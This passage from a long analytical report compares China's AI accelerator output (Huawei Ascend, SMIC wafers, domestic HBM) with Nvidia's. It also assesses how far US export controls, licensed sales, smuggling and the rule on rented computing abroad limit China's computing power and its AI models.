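| 2025 | Epoch AI; Council on Foreign Relations | 0.8 million | up to 0.6 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million | 0.88 million |
| 2026 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 0.24 million | 0.12 million |
| 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million | 1 million |
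| 2027 | Council on Foreign Relations | 4 million | 2 million |
| 2027 | Morgan Stanley's wafer limit | 4.3 million | 2.2 million |
| no fixed year | SemiAnalysis' wafer limit | 4.8 million | 2.4 million |
| 2027 | memory formula, Chinese HBM only | 0.85 million | 0.43 million |
| 2028 | Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | – | just under 1 million |

The estimates differ mainly on which part runs out first. Those based on SMIC's wafers give more than 4 million accelerators a year, while those based on Chinese HBM give well under a million. The last row for 2027 uses about 400,000 CXMT wafers, SemiAnalysis' forecast after the five-month delay, and a 70 percent share for Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations' figure of 4 million is close to the wafer limits, so Huawei could reach it only with several times as much memory as in that row, or by making mostly 950PRs.

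Kessler's figure for 2025 is a quarter of the others. That would make sense if he counted only what Chinese factories could make from start to finish, since many of the chips Huawei sold that year contained dies from TSMC. Some press figures count dies rather than accelerators, which doubles the total for any accelerator that has two.

Even the high estimates of China's output are small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) uses these figures to estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. If Huawei makes four fifths of China's total, Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of Nvidia's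 output.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario, Huawei produces 5 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even though its production grows fivefold. If Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

Epoch AI's figures also indicate that memory will stop being Huawei's main problem around 2028. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage in total computing power in 2026 is almost 200 times, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, the HBM ratio should shrink to 11 as CXMT expands, while the ratio of computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, for a total advantage of about 100 times. More memory would then help Huawei less unless its chips also became faster.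 In an optimistic case for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of its median estimate for Nvidia in 2028.

### Chips made in China and parts from abroad

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calls it a common misconception that Huawei's 910C chip is made in China. According to Epoch AI, a teardown found compute dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, though SMIC also makes dies for the chip.

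By a rough calculation, SMIC probably made at most a third of the compute dies Huawei used for its 910B and 910C chips. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 600,000 single-die 910Bs, for a total of 2.4 million dies. If 20 percent of packages failed, Huawei used about 3 million dies, of which more than 2 million came from TSMC.

The share of Chinese parts is higher in 2026. This is how Epoch AI divides its estimate by source of memory:

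| Product | Units | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | non-HBM, probably Chinese | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 0.33 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 0.12 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled foreign HBM | 0.04 million |

The chips with Chinese memory make up two thirds of the units but less than 60 percent of the computing power, about half a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, so Huawei would have to replace more than a third of its computing power in 2027 to keep output level, unless it found more. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

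### Linking weaker chips into larger systems

A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so it is split across many, which have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia joins 72 chips in one rack with copper cables. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910Cs across 16 racks, using copper inside each rack and optical fibre between racks.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 with B200 chips |
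|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| H100-equivalents | 292 | 180 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip | 0.4 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Power | about 4 times as much | – |

Huawei's CloudMatrix system has 1.6 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 system and more than twice the memory bandwidth. But it uses four times as much electrical power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, so each operation takes about 2.5 times as much electricity. It also needs more than five times as many accelerators. Linking them lets Huawei run larger models and generate answers faster than it could with separate servers, but doesn't increase the total computing power Huawei can make.

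In both systems, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't maintain this across thousands of chips. Its Atlas 950 puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and connects eight groups through another layer of switches to reach 8,192. Huawei advertises 1 TB per second in each direction for every chip, but that is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and data for a distant chip then passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei displayed a machine with 1,024 chips in July 2026 and planned to sell the full version in the fourth quarter, according to 华尔街见闻.

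Mixture-of-experts models suit such a network well. They consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Operators can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores less and reads less from memory. The messages between chips are mostly tiny, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Software still has to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well this works across a whole system.

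Optical links use a lot of power and can cause frequent failures in large systems. For the Atlas 960, Huawei now plans a system of 4,096 chips that would ordinarily need 48,000 optical modules, almost 12 per chip. Even if each module failed once in 100 years on average, the system would lose more than one a day. Huawei says it will instead use 5,500 larger optical units placed close to the chips, which will save more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per chip, and let the system run twice as long between failures. The first of these systems is due on the market in the third quarter of 2027.

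### Horinger

The most detailed public estimate of a Chinese AI data centre concerns Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the campus's computers could use. They looked for moving fans and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. Then they used Huawei's sales at the time to estimate which chips were installed.

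Cottier and Bye found three AI buildings in operation at Horinger, with about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. These chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, though the uncertainty about Horinger alone would allow anything from 3 to 12 percent. Cottier and Bye know of only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

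A fourth building should raise the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A fifth, due in early 2028, has room for 100,000 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI assumes that they will be 950DTs and fill about 76 percent of the space, which would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and use 135 MW. The building that opened in August 2026 provides slightly more computing power with 83 MW, because it contains 910Cs. The comparison understates what the 950DT can do, because it excludes the chip's faster memory and 4-bit mode, but it shows how much electricity China will need for chips made by SMIC.

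China can afford that electricity, so its chips' high power use is a much smaller problem than their scarcity. Horinger's computers use about 170 MW. Running them all year would cost about $83 million, not counting cooling, at the $56 per megawatt-hour that Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions in 2025. That is little more than 1 percent of the site's capital cost, which Epoch AI puts at $6.4 billion. Since 2011, China has also added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has, according to SemiAnalysis.

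### Running models on Ascend

Running a model is easier for Huawei's chips than training one. Requests from different users don't depend on one another, so an operator can divide them among many small groups of accelerators, and if one group fails, the others keep working.

The best evidence that this works comes from DeepSeek. In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 and said the system already handled substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 input tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

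Those speeds are good enough for a commercial service, but they depend heavily on caching. When a request repeats earlier text, as in a long conversation, DeepSeek reuses stored results instead of processing it again. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives a cache hit rate of 97.2 percent, which leaves only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Each 950DT processes 26,000 new tokens a second at full load, or 930,000 counting cached ones. The figure of 138 tokens a second is for one stream of text, though the article's headline gives it as the speed of a whole card. DeepSeek's code also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but neither article compares the two.

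凤凰网 also reports revenue of about 118 yuan per card per hour at off-peak prices. A 950DT that earned this around the clock would earn back its September price of 250,000 yuan in about three months, before electricity, servers and other costs. That helps explain why Chinese companies buy every card they can get, even at prices close to Nvidia's.

### Training models on Ascend

Training is harder because thousands of accelerators work on the same calculation. After each step they exchange results and wait for the slowest, so one broken chip or congested link can hold up all the others. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

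Later attempts went better. Huawei says it did all the pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, for a 505-billion-parameter model on Ascend 910Bs. If the claim holds up, the model is the first of that size to be publicly released and trained without Nvidia chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). However, success on the 910B is weak evidence of China's manufacturing ability, because TSMC made many of the dies.

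A Huawei-led team also used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*. Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually takes far less computing power than pretraining. A thousand 910Cs is equal to less than 1 percent of the number of accelerators at Horinger.

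The largest claim comes from Meituan, a Chinese internet company, which says it trained a model with one trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. The number of chips is plausible, since Horinger alone has more than twice as many. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the training those chips did or how efficiently they ran.

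Huawei argues that its large linked systems solve the efficiency problem. In its simulation, a cluster of 100,000 chips built from systems of about 4,000 chips reached 2.75 times as much of its theoretical speed as one built from eight-chip servers. Huawei also says that communication takes up more than 40 percent of training time in ordinary clusters. If communication took 40 percent of the time, eliminating it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a gain of 2.75 times, it would have to take 64 percent. The simulated gain therefore requires either much slower communication in the ordinary cluster or other improvements as well.

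Software may improve faster than the chips. Huawei has open-sourced much of CANN and says that outsiders now account for 61 percent of its developers. Each large training run also exposes faults that Huawei can fix, much as Nvidia improved CUDA with the help of its biggest customers. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA, and Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

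## What the export controls still protect

The United States' lead over China can mean a better top chip, more total computing power, cheaper computing or better AI models. By late 2026, the lead was very large in total computing power but only months in AI models. People who disagree about whether the controls work often have different leads in mind.

### Four kinds of lead

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* described how the controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia and its American rival AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives three strategic reasons for these rules and their later updates, the first of which is to deny China the chips it needs for the future of AI and supercomputing. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, also from CSIS, says the intent is to keep China behind in computing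 capacity. The controls therefore aim most directly to protect the lead over China in total computing power.

| Lead | What the controls do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best chip | block sales of Nvidia's best chips and of EUV machines | Nvidia's B300 does five times as many 8-bit operations as Huawei's Ascend 950 |
| Total computing power | limit chips, memory, tools and rented computing | Nvidia produces about 25 times as much as Huawei |
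| Cost of computing | raise Chinese costs indirectly, through worse tools and scarce memory | Huawei's 950DT costs about 4.5 times as much per 8-bit operation as the B300 |
| Quality of AI models | limit the computing power available for training | best Chinese open model about three months behind |

Huawei's 950DT costs about $73,000 per H100-equivalent and Nvidia's B300 about $16,000, based on the 950DT's September price of about $37,000 and the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300. However, a Chinese company can't legally import a B300, and Morgan Stanley's analysts found Chinese accelerators cheaper to own than the Nvidia chips available in China.

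The controls affect AI models only by limiting access to chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would also have restricted exports of some models' weights, or parameters. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The argument from quantity

The Council on Foreign Relations bases its case for the controls on quantity, because in its scenario Huawei falls further behind Nvidia even as Huawei's production grows.

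How much computing power China would have had without the export controls is a better test of their effect than the growing gap. The gap could have widened anyway, because Nvidia was already far ahead and demand for its chips has soared. Without the controls, Huawei could use TSMC's factories and Korean memory to make far more accelerators than it does now, and Chinese internet companies could buy Nvidia's. The memory shortage is the best direct evidence that the controls matter, since Chinese buyers pay far more for HBM than buyers elsewhere.

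The early rules worked less well. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials relied too much on limiting interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Sellers could understate that speed or make it adjustable after the sale. Officials also underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

The argument from quantity has another weakness. It compares what each side makes, but Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips.

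### Nvidia chips sold under licence

US policy on legal sales has changed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the US government would receive 25 percent of the proceeds.

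In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export the H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review instead. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each chip to China to half the volume shipped to users in the United States. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment.

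Few chips arrived at first. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. Beijing was also holding back imports, and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

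Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200 family in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If an H200 costs $30,000, that would buy 80,000 chips, each about as fast at arithmetic as an H100. Huawei makes about 220,000 H100-equivalents in an average quarter of 2026, so one quarter of licensed sales could add more than a third to Huawei's quarterly output.

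In November Nvidia stopped shipping these chips and removed them from its sales forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the halt has raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement. In early December the rules still allowed H200 sales case by case. Congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, among other measures, to the annual defence bill. The act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, according to Faisal.

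### Smuggling and rented computing

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. There is no reliable public count of smuggled chips, but even a fairly small number would matter. At $40,000 each, a billion dollars would buy 25,000 B300s, or about 63,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than three quarters of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus.

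Renting is simpler, because the chips never enter China. A developer can send its data and code to a data centre abroad, train a model there and download the result. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. The practice is several years old. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that the Chinese AI company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips after losing the right to buy them.

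US law did not clearly cover rented computing, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS on a bill meant to fix this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and later passed a revised one. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that chips for companies headquartered in China need a licence even when they go to foreign branches. But data centres that had already received chips without the right licence could keep using them for the time being, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

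The rule of 19 November 2026 goes much further. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For one chip, this is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on:

H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

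12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of Horinger. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule also applies if the owner starts serving Chinese customers later. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule separately requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to qualifying American companies.

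If officials enforce it, the rule should end most legal large-scale training by Chinese companies on American chips abroad. Chinese customers could still use other companies to hide their identity, or split their work across unconnected sites. Splitting up the work is much more practical for answering users' requests than for training, which needs fast links between chips.

Enforcement is uncertain because Commerce, which has to enforce the rule, may not have wanted it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted to the end.

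### What China would have built anyway

Critics argue that the controls speed up China's own industry and take revenue from the Western companies that fund research. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. American Affairs argues that the controls added "rocket fuel" to Chinese toolmakers' efforts and that withholding critical technologies has failed.

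China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022. SMEE began work on scanners in 2002, and a national science plan of 2006 named lithography as a strategic technology. Much of the state money and research would have come without the controls. In the article by Ma, Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing research institute, says the replacement of foreign chips is unstoppable whether Washington tightens or eases its rules. If Xiang is right, the controls can't be the main cause of that replacement.

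The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. American Affairs argues that without the controls, Chinese factories would have remained reluctant to use worse domestic machines. It expects that by 2028 every new factory in China could run with half its tools made domestically, even without state support, which it says was inconceivable in 2022. Some of the best evidence comes from two memory makers, YMTC, which has worked without new American tools since 2022, and CXMT, which has done so since January 2025 and has become a testing ground for Chinese replacements. The controls probably brought forward Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools by several years. They did much less for lithography, where factories could still buy ASML's older scanners.

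China can become more self-sufficient in chips and still have less computing power than it would have had without the export controls. Suppose that without controls it would have bought 3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and made 300,000, making it 9 percent self-sufficient. If it instead makes 1.1 million and obtains 400,000 from abroad, it is 73 percent self-sufficient but has less than half as much computing power. The foreign purchase figures are invented, but the example shows why fast growth in China's chip industry doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

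The evidence for lost revenue is mixed. A policy report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in other countries had used unilateral American controls to win Chinese customers. It recommended fewer such controls and more agreements with allies. But China spent far more with the five largest toolmakers in 2024 than in 2022, so the controls have not yet left the industry short of money for research. The greater risk is that Chinese toolmakers will take that business permanently and then compete abroad.

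Huang's argument also requires Nvidia's sales to take business from Huawei. For now they would mostly add to China's computing power, because Huawei can't meet demand and sells what it makes. Over time, Nvidia sales could keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software and slow improvements to Huawei's. That would require Beijing to let in enough Nvidia chips, which it has been reluctant to do.

### Design software

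Chip designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. It turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors, then checks that signals arrive on time and that the factory can make the layout. Three suppliers dominate the market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and a US-based division of Germany's Siemens.

In August 2022 the United States restricted exports of software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, the kind TSMC uses at 2 nm. In May 2025 it told the three main suppliers of chip-design software to stop most sales to China, but it lifted the order in July during trade talks. Huawei, which is on the Entity List, still can't buy the leading design tools.

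Software is a weaker choke point than lithography because people can copy it and keep using old versions. But each new manufacturing process needs its own design kit, a set of files that describes its transistors, wires and layout rules. TSMC and the software suppliers develop these kits together over years, while SMIC and Huawei have to do much of that work themselves. Poor tools don't stop a chip from working, but they can make it larger, slower or less efficient. For example, the Kirin 9030 uses only one type of standard cell, which STEEL Team and colleagues attribute partly to China's design software.

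Xiaomi's phone chips suggest that Chinese designers can produce good chips when they have access to foreign tools and factories. According to American Affairs, the company can still have TSMC make its phone processors at 3 nm. Chinese designers of AI chips have far fewer options, and the November rule makes it harder for them to work with TSMC.

### Why the models are closer than the chips

The chip gap looks much larger than the model gap, even when both are measured in time. If Nvidia's output of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, a 25-fold gap would equal about three and a half years of growth. But in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese open model only about three months behind the best public closed ones. Anyone can download an open model's weights, while a closed model's weights are kept private.

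Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of model capability. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or accidentally train on the questions, so the private results are probably the better guide. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

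The choice of test can greatly change the measured gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* put DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 almost ten months behind. On SemiAnalysis's scores, the same model was nearly level with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

Even a gap of eight to ten months is much smaller than the chip gap, partly because training a leading model takes only a small share of a country's computing power. Suppose an American developer gets a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and uses a tenth of that for its largest training run. A Chinese developer could match the run with 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what Huawei makes in the year. That would still be an unusual concentration of chips, almost three times the size of Horinger. Chinese developers also train on Nvidia chips, which Huawei's production figures don't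 include.

Followers can also save effort by reading published research, avoiding methods that failed and training their models on the answers of better ones. General improvements in training methods help less over such a short time. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two thirds each year, waiting three months would save only 24 percent.

Benchmarks measure how good a model's answers are, but total computing power determines how many people and AI agents can use the model at once and limits how many experiments a developer can run. China can therefore have a model nearly as good as the leading one but run far fewer copies of it. A short delay can also be valuable to the leader. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

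### Whether good-enough chips suffice

Good Chinese models are evidence that the controls matter less than their supporters think. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made this case in his 2025 interview, saying that linking many chips could make up for weaker individual ones. DeepSeek's commercial service on the Ascend 950 shows that this works for running models, and China has enough electricity to make inefficient chips affordable to run.

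Ren's argument is much stronger on the quality of individual chips than on their number. Huawei would need many more chips than Nvidia to match Nvidia's computing power, but it makes far fewer. The shortage may last. According to Ma, SMIC's Zhao Haijun said in November that supply and demand for AI memory could balance after mid-2028, while computing chips might remain scarce. Existing Chinese chips may be good enough to run a chatbot with many users, but China doesn't have enough of them to give every company large teams of AI agents.

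### What a delay is worth

Another argument for the controls is that they delay China, even if it will eventually catch up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made this argument in January 2025. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. Even a temporary American lead might then become permanent, because AI systems could help build better ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

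The value of the delay depends on when such AI arrives. If the decisive years come before 2030, the controls will limit China's computing power through most of them, because AI Futures Project doesn't expect Chinese scanners to make 7 nm chips on a large scale until the 2030s. If the decisive years come in the 2040s, China may have its own EUV machines by then, and the boost the controls gave its toolmakers will be a drawback of the policy.

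Amodei's argument is weaker if AI improves gradually and no single period is decisive. More computing power would still be an advantage every year, but a temporary lead would be less likely to become permanent. The small gap between American and Chinese models also weakens the argument. If Chinese developers can reproduce a breakthrough within a year, the United States would have to very quickly turn its lead into a lasting advantage, or benefit mainly from using the new AI on a larger scale.

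### Military use

Most weapons don't need advanced chips. Missiles, radars and radios stay in service for decades, and their designers usually prefer older chips that have proved reliable. China makes such chips in large volumes. The controls on AI chips and advanced tools therefore do little to limit China's production of conventional weapons.

Advanced chips matter more for work that needs a lot of computing, such as training large models, searching satellite images and intercepted messages, and simulating nuclear explosions. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting profit above national security. She said that no American she had met wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

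Keeping such chips from a particular military user is very hard. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained restricted chips, according to CSIS's account of the early controls. A laboratory might need only a few thousand accelerators, and Chinese companies produce the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s a year. The government can also give the armed forces priority.

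The controls could have more effect if the armed forces wanted to run AI on a very large scale, for example to analyse thousands of video feeds around the clock. The military would then compete for accelerators with Chinese companies that need them to train models and serve customers. Beijing could still give the military priority, but the controls would worsen the resulting shortage for those companies.
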